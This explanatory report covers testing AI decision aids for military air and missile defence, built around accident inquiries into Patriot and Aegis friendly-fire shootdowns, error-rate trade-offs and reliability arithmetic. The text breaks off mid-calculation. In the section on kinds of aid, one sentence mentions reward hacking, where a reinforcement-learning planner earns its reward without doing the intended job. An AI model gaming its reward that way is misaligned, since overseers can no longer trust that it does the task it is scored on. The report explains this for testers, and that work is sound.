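# Testing and validating AI decision aids for time-critical military operations

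## What time-critical decision aids do and how militaries test them

A decision aid is software that classifies, warns, ranks or recommends to help a person, or a machine acting under a person's authority, decide. Armed forces rely on such software most when they have only seconds or minutes to judge whether a radar contact is hostile, whether a missile warning is real, or which weapon to use against which target. Some aids in service today date from the early 1980s and follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Newer ones learn from data, and a few use the same kind of language model as commercial chatbots. Before a commander can rely on an aid, testers have to find out how often it errs, under what conditions, and whether its users would notice the errors in time.

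One such decision arose during the Iraq war, in the early hours of 23 March 2003. A US Army crew in Kuwait was operating a Patriot battery, a radar and missile unit that defends ground troops against air attack. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the display showed a symbol for an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The object's flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for such missiles, and it had not answered the battery's IFF query (identification friend or foe, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code). The crew fired, as its rules of engagement allowed, and shot down a British Tornado with faulty IFF equipment.

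That minute was roughly the crew's time budget, the time between the first usable sensor data and the last moment at which acting still helps. The hostile label was a false alarm, a warning or hostile classification when no threat exists. The outcome was fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. A crew that trusts the label also risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checks, which can lead it to act on wrong advice or miss what the machine missed. Patriot training, if anything, encouraged this. According to the Ministry of Defence, crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

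### From detection to action

Getting from a sensor reading to a shot takes six steps: detect, track, identify, recommend, approve and act. People now rarely do the first two by hand. A radar picks up an echo, or an infrared satellite picks up the heat of a rocket motor, and software separates that signal from the background noise. Tracking software then combines successive detections into a track, a running estimate of where the object is and where it is heading.

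Identification means working out what each track is. Patriot's software does this from the flight profile and the IFF reply, and the crew sees mainly the result. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, from April 2003, describes a digital map of the sky with moving icons for friend, foe or unknown, much like an air traffic controller's screen. The software has therefore already classified the track when a crew member looks at it, and anyone who doubts an icon has to find evidence against it elsewhere. Course slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) mention the track's flight history and reports from radar aircraft as possible sources, but checking them uses up part of the same minute the crew has to decide.

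The aid may then rank the threats and propose a weapon for each. When there is more time, it may propose a course of action, a plan that assigns forces and weapons to targets over time. The choice of weapon matters even when the target is clearly hostile. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reports that crews in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with what, and that they sometimes fired missiles costing up to $4 million at drones that could cost about $10,000.

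Militaries most often keep a person at the approval step. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless that person stops it. Patriot allows something close to both. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides explain that in semi-automatic mode, the system prompts the crew and the crew responds, which takes longer but leaves more of the thinking to people. In automatic mode, the system engages without crew input. Machines largely carry out the last step, action, in both modes, since a missile in flight steers itself or follows a computer's guidance.

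The formal mode is a poor guide to how much a person really decides. John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory traced Patriot's history in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) and found that engineers had gradually added automation until the crews were supervising a machine instead of operating one. Designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to which tasks this left to people, or whether people could reasonably perform them. Hawley's standard is that soldiers must be the ultimate decision makers when a battery fires, and a crew that approves whatever the computer proposes does not meet it.

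### Time budgets

Warships have the least time to react. Commander Jeremy Robertson, whose destroyer fought off Houthi missiles and drones from Yemen, said encounters with anti-ship ballistic missiles lasted well under half a minute, in Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024). *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, an undated text on US Navy equipment, gives a slightly longer time for cruise missiles, counted from first detection to engagement. SSDS software connects a ship's existing sensors and weapons so that the ship can react fast enough. Time is short partly because a sea-skimming missile descends to within a few metres of the surface and may escape detection until it is very close, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).

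Most published figures for ballistic missiles are flight times. These are an upper limit on the time available for a decision, because detection takes up some of the flight at the start and interception some of it at the end. Daily Alert, a news digest relaying a Times of Israel report, says that in one Iranian attack on Israel the drones needed several hours to arrive, the cruise missiles more than an hour and the ballistic missiles only minutes. Intercontinental ballistic missiles allow more time than those ballistic missiles did. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, a lecture on the planned US missile shield, divides their flight into a boost phase of two to five minutes, a long midcourse through space and a terminal phase of under a minute. Space-based interceptors would have to act in the boost phase, and *The "Golden Dome"*, an American Physical Society meeting abstract, estimates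 that they would usually need 30 seconds or more just to identify their target.

Missile warning takes place during the same missile flight but informs a different decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons in reply. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, estimates that a US satellite detects a Russian launch after about one minute. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of how much time the president has left after the mechanical and administrative steps. Satellite operators, by contrast, usually learn of a possible collision days ahead. Orbital Radar's tutorial *Screening windows* gives seven days as the standard look-ahead, and NASA places the final decision to manoeuvre late in that period.

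| Decision | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ship self-defence, anti-ship ballistic missile | 9–20 seconds, start to finish | Military Times |
| Ship self-defence, cruise missile | under 1 minute from detection to engagement | *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* |
| Patriot crew, apparent anti-radiation missile | about 1 minute to decide | Ministry of Defence |
| Ballistic missile defence, short-range Iraqi missiles | 3–7 minutes of flight | MIT OpenCourseWare |
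| Ballistic missile defence, Iran to Israel | about 10 minutes of flight | Daily Alert |
| Ballistic missile defence, intercontinental missile | 20–30 minutes of midcourse flight | Lamb |
| Missile warning, US president's decision | under 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Satellite manoeuvre | final decision 12–24 hours before closest approach | NASA |
| Planned air strike | no fixed figure; the attacker's own schedule sets the deadline | – |

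In planned strikes, no incoming weapon forces the pace. This section includes them because the same kinds of software now help to choose targets, and because a headquarters can create its own time pressure by asking for more targets per day than its staff can check.

### Kinds of decision aid

Militaries have used computerised decision support since the 1970s, and the label "AI" now covers very different systems. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military system will not always apply to another. Likewise, a test suited to one type will not always suit another.

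Rule-based automation applies conditions that people wrote down, for instance that a fast, steeply descending object with no IFF reply counts as a missile. It fails when a rule fits the world badly. Patriot's criteria in 2003 are an example: its programmers had drawn on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. Engineers can at least read such a rule and trace a mistake to it. For testers this kind of AI is "just software", in the words of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and standard software testing applies. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War.)

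A machine-learning classifier derives its rule from examples, such as thousands of images labeled "tank" or "truck". The rule is stored in numerical parameters, hundreds of millions of them in some vision models, which generally have no plain meaning that an engineer could check. Small changes in the input can change which label the classifier assigns. Performance can also fall under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, as when a model trained on summer images is used in snow. The guidebook therefore calls for separate measurements of average and worst-case performance. Ordinary statistical test designs can measure the average, but to find the worst case, testers have to search for failures, using the result of each trial to choose the next.

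Planning algorithms search through possible assignments of weapons to targets and rank them by a score. An algorithm can work as designed and still produce a bad plan because the score leaves out something important or an earlier step supplied a wrong track. Some planners follow hand-written search procedures. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy from success or failure at the end of a task. For these, the guidebook tells testers to look for "reward hacking", where the model earns its reward without doing the intended job. Testers have to judge whole plans, mostly in simulation, so the quality of the simulator limits what they can learn.

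Language models generate text in response to text, and vendors advertise them to militaries for briefings, reports and explanations. An AI agent uses a language model to choose its own steps, use tools and keep memory between steps. A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, and an agent can carry an early mistake into all its later steps. Users also give these models tasks they were not explicitly trained to do. Testers therefore have to ask which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does the current one. In February 2025 the guidebook described the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy.

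Real products combine these types. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, from the US software company Palantir, as a platform where vision models detect vehicles, language software processes text feeds, user-defined rules trigger alerts and users can ask questions in plain language. Much of that description rests on the company's own claims. Still, a single accuracy figure for such a product would mean little, because each part can fail in its own way and pass its errors on to the next.

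### What testers check

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need in real use. In the Tornado case, as far as the published inquiry shows, the Patriot computer applied its criteria correctly, so it would have passed verification on that point. The failure was one of validation, because the criteria did not suit an airspace full of returning coalition aircraft, at least one of which had an IFF set that was not working.

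Developmental tests take place during design, mostly on components and under controlled conditions. For example, an engineer might replay recorded tracks through a classifier. Operational tests put the whole system, with typical operators, under realistic conditions, before or after fielding. A tired crew might have to use it with many aircraft to track and a broken radio. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires plans for testing under realistic conditions, including interference by an adversary. Combat can also count as evidence. DOT&E, the office that oversees US operational testing, listed operations during the 12-day war between Iran and Israel alongside flight tests among the missile-defence demonstrations of fiscal year 2025.

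A National Academies committee found in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that there is no clear line between the two kinds of test for AI, because developers keep changing the software after fielding and some systems keep learning from new data. Each change can make an old test result out of date. The committee wanted instruments inside fielded systems to monitor their performance over time.

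Tests also have to establish an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions for which a system has been tested and approved. For an aircraft, this might be a range of altitudes and speeds and a list of permissible weather. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly within its envelope, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the rough region near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, many machine-learning models can produce unacceptable results intermittently throughout the range, not just near its edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where. One response is run-time assurance, in which a simple, separately verified monitor takes over when a complex controller is about to break a safety limit.

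An assurance case brings these pieces together in a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The top claim might be that a classifier, in a given region and against given threats, will label friendly aircraft hostile no more often than an agreed rate. Narrower claims support it: the software meets its specification, the specification suits the local air traffic, and crews catch most of the remaining errors. Each needs its own evidence, which could be code tests for the first, recorded flights for the second and crew trials for the third. The case also has to state its assumptions, and critics often do best to start with those. An assurance case for Patriot that assumed every friendly aircraft had a working IFF set would have looked sound until Patriot shot down a British Tornado whose IFF was not working.

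### False alarms and missed threats

A classifier can err in two directions. It can raise a false alarm, or it can miss a real threat. Suppose an aid gives every track a threat score *s* and calls it hostile when *s* reaches a threshold *t*. Then

false-alarm rate = P(*s* ≥ *t* | friendly)

miss rate = P(*s* < *t* | hostile)

Raising the threshold *t* means that fewer friendly tracks are labeled hostile but more missiles are missed. In a hypothetical day with 1,000 friendly tracks and 10 missiles, an aid might label 20 friendly tracks and 9 missiles hostile at a threshold of 70, and 2 friendly tracks and 6 missiles hostile at 90. The stricter setting mislabels 18 fewer friendly tracks but misses three more missiles. At the looser setting, 20 of the 29 hostile labels are wrong, although the aid mislabels only 2% of friendly tracks. Where friends far outnumber enemies, even a low error rate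 can produce mostly false alarms.

The Tornado inquiry called for much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq. Those might well have spared the aircraft, but they would have raised the chance of missing a missile that intelligence had not foreseen. False alarms also use up attention, even when nobody fires. The German Aerospace Center's *Collision avoidance* cites about 600,000 satellite conjunction messages a day in 2023, three times the rate of 2020. Software does most of the sorting, but the go/no-go decision remains a key step.

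Only better information reduces both errors at once. A valid reply to the encrypted IFF query would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification without making Patriot less sensitive to real missiles. Waiting can also provide information. The inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. NASA's satellite operators routinely benefit from waiting, since many predicted collisions become unlikely before they must commit to a manoeuvre. A crew under apparent attack has much less time to wait, and testing operators with unlimited time will reveal little about how they would perform with one minute.

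No single method can both reproduce that minute with all its causes and repeat it often enough to measure an error rate. Investigators can reconstruct a real failure in detail but have few cases to study, while researchers can run thousands of laboratory trials but without lives at stake. Each kind of evidence for relying on decision aids therefore has to be weighed separately, beginning with the accidents.

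## Accident investigations: Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg

Accident inquiries provide a record of how crews behaved under real attack, which no test does. Investigators replay radar and voice recordings, read logs and interview the people who were on watch. The armed forces usually investigate their own accidents. The US Navy calls such an inquiry a JAGMAN, short for Manual of the Judge Advocate General (Breaking Defense, 2025). Investigators often have to assign blame as well as find causes, which can draw attention towards the last person who could have stopped the shot.

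In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf and killed everyone on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's automated system for tracking aircraft and missiles and controlling the weapons used against them. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed, but sailors in the combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew fights, reported that it was descending. The captain acted on a spoken report of the descent and took the airliner for an attacking fighter. A test of the altitude tracking alone would have found nothing wrong.

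At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, during the Gulf War of 1991, the fault lay in the software. A Patriot battery's clock drifted further the longer the battery ran, until the radar was looking for an incoming Iraqi missile in the wrong part of the sky. Drift of this kind comes from rounding. One tenth has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form, so a computer that counts time in tenths of a second has to cut the number short. Suppose, as an illustration, that it keeps 23 binary places and runs for 100 hours. Then

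error per tick = 0.8 ÷ 2²³ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

number of ticks = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

accumulated error ≈ 0.34 seconds

A missile flying at 1,700 metres per second covers nearly 600 metres in that time. After one hour of running, the clock error would shift the missile's calculated position by only about 6 metres, so a short test could easily miss the problem. Engineers who suspect such a fault can reproduce it by leaving the machine switched on, but they have no comparable way to reproduce a misheard or mistaken report in a crowded control room.

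The Army had good reason to study the Vincennes shootdown, because Patriot crews also supervised a fast, automated air defence system. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, discussed the shootdown widely. But Hawley found no mention of it in the two decades of human-factors assessments of Patriot that he examined for his 2007 review.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

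About 60 Patriot fire units from the United States and four allies took part in the Iraq war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense. The units' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, although they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so nearly everything flying above the units was friendly.

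The British Tornado was the first aircraft Patriot shot down, and the inquiries into its loss stressed different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the aircraft's IFF transponder had failed, that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and that nobody had been negligent. The British inquiry had faulted Patriot's criteria as well as the IFF set. The US Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard" in a classified report from which Hawley quotes a few lines.

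These findings are compatible, but they lead to different repairs, and someone who had read only Central Command's statement would start with the aircraft.

Sources also disagree about the decision time. Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry puts it at one minute. They may have started counting at different moments. Anyone recreating the accident in a simulator has to pick a figure, and the choice matters a great deal because a crew can make at least one outside check in a minute, but probably none in ten seconds.

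Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews, a trade newspaper. Besides the two shootdowns, the Defense Science Board describes a third fratricide incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after the aircraft's crew mistook it for an enemy missile site. This was evidently the same encounter. The first misidentification led to the second, because the radar's lock gave the crew reason to treat the radar as hostile.

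The following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces this accident to a precaution commanders took after the Tornado shootdown, when they told fire units to keep their launchers on standby. The units stayed in automatic mode, but the computer could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before anyone did so.

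Then radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare for an engagement, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

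The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker picked up the F/A-18, which was flying nearby.

Better IFF might not have prevented this, since the track on the screen did not come from an aircraft that could have answered a query. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would also have been irrelevant. Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few points at which to intervene, so commanders used the launcher's status as a makeshift control. That control failed when an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to shoot. The computer and the crew's procedures could each have passed if tested separately.

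Hawley attributes the mode's all-or-nothing design to Safeguard, the 1970s American system from which engineers adapted it. Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Its designers could accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war, and it did not have to pick out enemies among thousands of friendly aircraft. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is much more crowded and targets are harder to identify.

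An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and calls it hindsight bias. The director had followed his training, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18. It is reasonable to raise his objection against many inquiries, because investigators know which signal on the screen was important, while the crew had to find it among the others.

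### Why the crews trusted the computer

When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, Army guidance told units not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles left crews too little time to manage every step by hand, so units used the mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The war left the Army very confident in automatic mode, although Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides. Afterwards, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

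Operational tests before 2003 had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and trainers did not teach crews about it. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known mistakes, but nobody had tested whether they could. The Army board criticised training built on "rote drills", which taught crews to carry out routines quickly but gave them little practice in judging unusual tracks.

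Testers had already seen this error in the software, but they relied on the crew to correct it without measuring whether the crew could. To test the whole system, they would have had to include misclassified friendly tracks and record how many the crew caught and how quickly.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. He says a member of the later inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything. Much of what he reports about the Army board comes from documents that outsiders cannot read. But the Defense Science Board did its own review and reached similar conclusions about crews who had learned to trust the software. It asked for more operator control and for training in which crews face confusing scenarios without advance notice.

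The panel also found problems that no crew could have solved. The Mode IV version of IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships were weak. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes poor. With such weak links, a crew may have no other evidence to check a hostile symbol against, so advising it to do so is of limited use.

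### Eighteen per cent and "substantial success"

US Patriot units fought 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore gives a fratricide rate of 18%. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study by Hawley's team, considered that rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board reviewed the same campaign and judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The panel counted eight successes, which other sensors had observed, and one probable success.

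The two judgements rest on different denominators:

| Question | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of US Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft? | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| What share of threatening missiles did Patriot probably stop? | 9 of 9, one of them uncertain | 89–100% |
| How often did a coalition sortie end in a Patriot shootdown? | 2 of about 41,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |

The first row would matter most to a commander deciding whether to trust a hostile label, the second to troops beneath a missile's flight path, and the third to pilots. Many sorties probably never came near a Patriot battery, so the average in the third row understates the risk for those that did.

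None of these figures is a false-alarm rate. Calculating one would require the number of friendly tracks the batteries observed and the number the computer labeled hostile, including those on which crews held fire. The Defense Science Board's summary says only that the possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. With that many observations, even a very rare fault will produce some casualties. The 18% is closer to the share of wrong hostile labels among those that led to a shot, but two events in eleven are too few to estimate even that share precisely.

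The nine missile-defence engagements were against Iraqi missiles that were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. The panel added that their short range still made them somewhat demanding targets. The results are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence of how Patriot would perform against a large salvo or faster missiles.

The record left much open to interpretation, and outside reactions at the time differed. A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the panel had validated that the system performed as designed. That may well be true, but it is a claim about verification. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, thought that operators had trusted the system's choice of targets too much and could have had more say without much delay. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said Patriot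 had probably saved hundreds of lives, though the article gives no calculation to support his estimate.

The panel's main remedy for Patriot itself was more human control, but the panel acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic design. Hawley agrees that a crew that distrusts the computer too much could be overwhelmed in such an attack. The right amount of trust depends on what is in the air, so a single setting for the whole war was bound to suit some days badly. The panel counted roughly 4,000 friendly sorties in Iraq for every enemy missile, so the case for a slower and more sceptical crew there was strong.

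### A larger crew for Patriot

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the coalition never learned what harm the restriction would have done. Similar limits were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

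The Army also tried a solution closer to the battery, a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, while testing a new software version. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. Two people in a van had previously handled engagements. The idea was that a larger team with more complete information would make better decisions, provided it could still make them in time.

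The trial followed months of preparation in 2005 and 2006, but soldiers had attended the planned training events without reaching the planned standard of performance. Fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", and the crews' poor preparation made it hard to judge the new software and command post. Army evaluators concluded that the software demanded more from operators than the existing training standard provided. Even so, the Army mostly passed over the human problems in its request to release the software, according to Hawley.

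In 2017 he reported some improvement. The Army had added oversight to engagement decisions, and trainees learned how to query a classification and practised with incidents like those of 2003. But training was not much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

The Navy already had much of what the Army wanted. A cruiser has a staffed combat information centre, its own sensors, data links to other ships and aircraft, and a captain aboard to make the decision. Vincennes had such a centre in 1988. The Gettysburg accident is a better test of this arrangement because the ship was a recently modernised Aegis cruiser and investigators had detailed records from both the ship and the aircraft.

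### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Gettysburg was the air defence command ship for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. It was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation that included its air defence equipment, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, its crew mistook two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them.

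For weeks before the shootdown, the ship's IFF equipment and its Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share positions and tracks, had been working poorly and dropping out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on several intermittent faults, including out-of-date IFF information on the display and IFF replies that did not match tracks from other sensors. Sailors did not properly report these problems up the chain of command, and those on watch that night did not know that IFF was failing.

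Gettysburg's crew also did not know the group well, having operated with it on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. The cruiser entered the theatre on 18 December, and its crew took no part in planning the 21 December strikes on Yemen. Air Force Times, which gives the fullest published timeline from the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the plan for defending the group's airspace had not reached every unit involved.

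The strikes began at around 5 p.m., and Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis answered with drones and missiles earlier than the Navy had expected, so commanders switched some strike aircraft to defending the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors about it. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed.

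Other sources of information were weak at the same time. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before it fired. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. In the combat information centre, the two approaching Super Hornets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The team there had just been through a missile attack and thought its own aircraft were back on the carrier, so an unknown track heading for the ships looked like another cruise missile.

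Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu, Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles. The crew of the first Super Hornet, a tanker on its way to land, watched one missile climb and turn towards them. They ejected before it hit, and both survived. The second aircraft had just refueled from the tanker. Its pilot accelerated, and the other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind before falling into the sea. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

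The strike group's military lawyer noticed the mistake almost at once, seeing blue (friendly) symbols at 11:25 where the display had earlier shown a hostile cruise missile. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But according to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

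The investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes them as blaming a failure of "formal forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates and colleagues speaking up when they see a mistake. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. The captain had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team was unable to help him regain it. The investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

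The Army hoped to solve this problem with a larger team, but a larger team had not solved it in the Gettysburg case. The correct identification was available within the strike group but did not reach the captain in time. Vincennes had a similar failure inside a single ship. The Gettysburg investigators also listed the crew's excessive reliance on information from the ship's systems, Breaking Defense reports, and the sailors relied on IFF without being told that it had failed. That looks like automation bias, so the technical problems were more than background to a human failure. Investigators can recognise this pattern afterwards, but measuring how strongly a display influences a crew requires controlled experiments with operators.

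The Navy's public accounts of the findings emphasize different causes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. Its summary of the shootdown does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis software. But at a briefing on the same day, a Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was in the software and affected other ships. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Navy has also started 15 training initiatives.

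The fleet was running software with a fault in the function that separates friends from enemies (IFF), and the Navy's account suggests that it understood the extent of the fault only after losing an aircraft. Some crews noticed IFF failing from day to day, but a single crew was much less able to work out that the cause lay in software used across the fleet. Working that out required collecting and comparing fault reports from many ships, and Gettysburg's reports had not travelled properly up its chain of command.

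The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. It redacted the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions from the investigation report, so outsiders cannot judge how the investigators weighed his decision against the equipment he had. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had not properly assessed the combined risk from the group's equipment and training.

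### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Before an inquiry publishes its findings, even the type of weapon involved can be uncertain. On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down the aircraft during an Iranian attack. Many people would take this to mean a ground-based missile battery, and anyone who knew about Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 might have thought of that system.

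Central Command had not said whether the missiles came from the ground or the air, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The article cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single pilot had launched three missiles at the American jets, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. Iran claimed that it had shot down the jets.

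The fighter account is more specific than the first one but weakly sourced. *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, from the Greek news site Zougla, reports that the Journal relied on three people who knew the early findings and that Reuters could not confirm the story. Central Command declined to comment while its investigation continued. In September, Congressional Research Service figures still listed the aircraft as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*), which is consistent with either account.

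Which version is correct matters for the study of decision aids. If a ground battery fired, the mistake might involve automatic classification, as in the Tornado case. If a pilot fired, investigators would need to know what he saw, whether he queried the jets by IFF and what ground controllers had told him. It was unclear in the first days whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The three aircraft should not be counted as errors by automated air defences until investigators publish their findings.

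### What the inquiries can and cannot establish

The next table sorts the findings on the three shootdowns of friendly aircraft for which findings have been published. The categories overlap. For example, a friendly aircraft that appears as "unknown" is a display problem for the crew, but the cause may be software or a missing signal.

| Kind of cause | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
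|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Code apparently worked as written, but with overly broad criteria | False track from radar interference passed as a ballistic missile | IFF fault in Aegis software, also present on other ships |
| Display | Missile symbol for a friendly aircraft | Missile track where there was no missile | Friendly aircraft shown as "unknown" |
| Training | Rote drills and unquestioning trust in the system | Same training; director unaware or forgetful of the automatic mode | Little practice with the strike group |
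| Procedure | Rules allowed self-defence fire on the computer's classification | Launchers on standby while batteries stayed in automatic mode | Air defence plan not shared with all units; late response to the mistake |
| Missing data | No IFF reply; poor links to other sensors | Poor links to other sensors | Degraded IFF and Link 16; problems with airborne radar |

Almost every cell in the table is filled, partly because investigators work backwards from an accident. They will find weak training, awkward displays and broken equipment, because most units have some of each. They cannot easily tell which of these problems are also present when nothing goes wrong. To find out, they would have to examine similar crews that faced similar tracks and held fire, which they rarely have a reason to do.

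Near misses seldom get as much attention as accidents. The close calls of 1991 survive only as anecdotes. Central Command's first statement on Gettysburg mentioned only the aircraft that the ship had destroyed. The missile that passed behind the second jet entered the official public account a year later, in an investigation that the Navy had opened because of the shootdown. If both missiles had missed, the Navy might have compiled a much smaller file or none at all.

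Correct decisions leave even fewer records. More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, and the Navy has acknowledged several risky faults in Aegis software over that period. The Gettysburg investigation covers one ship on one night. Calculating an error rate would require counting the friendly aircraft that all those ships tracked, the wrong labels that appeared on their screens, and the times a sailor noticed a wrong label before anybody fired.

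## How much testing would prove a system reliable

Unlike accident investigators, who depend on what the equipment recorded, testers can decide in advance how many trials to run and can log the uneventful ones too. This gives them the denominator for a failure rate, which the Patriot and Gettysburg inquiries lacked. The number of trials they need depends on how reliable the system must be and how confident they want to be in the result.

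### Runs without a failure

Let *R* be a system's reliability, the probability that it handles one trial correctly. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* correct results in a row is

P(no failures in *n* trials) = *R*ⁿ

A poor system can have a lucky run. To guard against this with confidence *C*, testers choose *n* large enough that a system with reliability *R* would get through without a failure with probability of at most 1 − *C*:

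*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 95% confidence in a reliability of 95%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so testers need 59 trials. The number rises quickly with the reliability they want to show, and a single failure raises it further:

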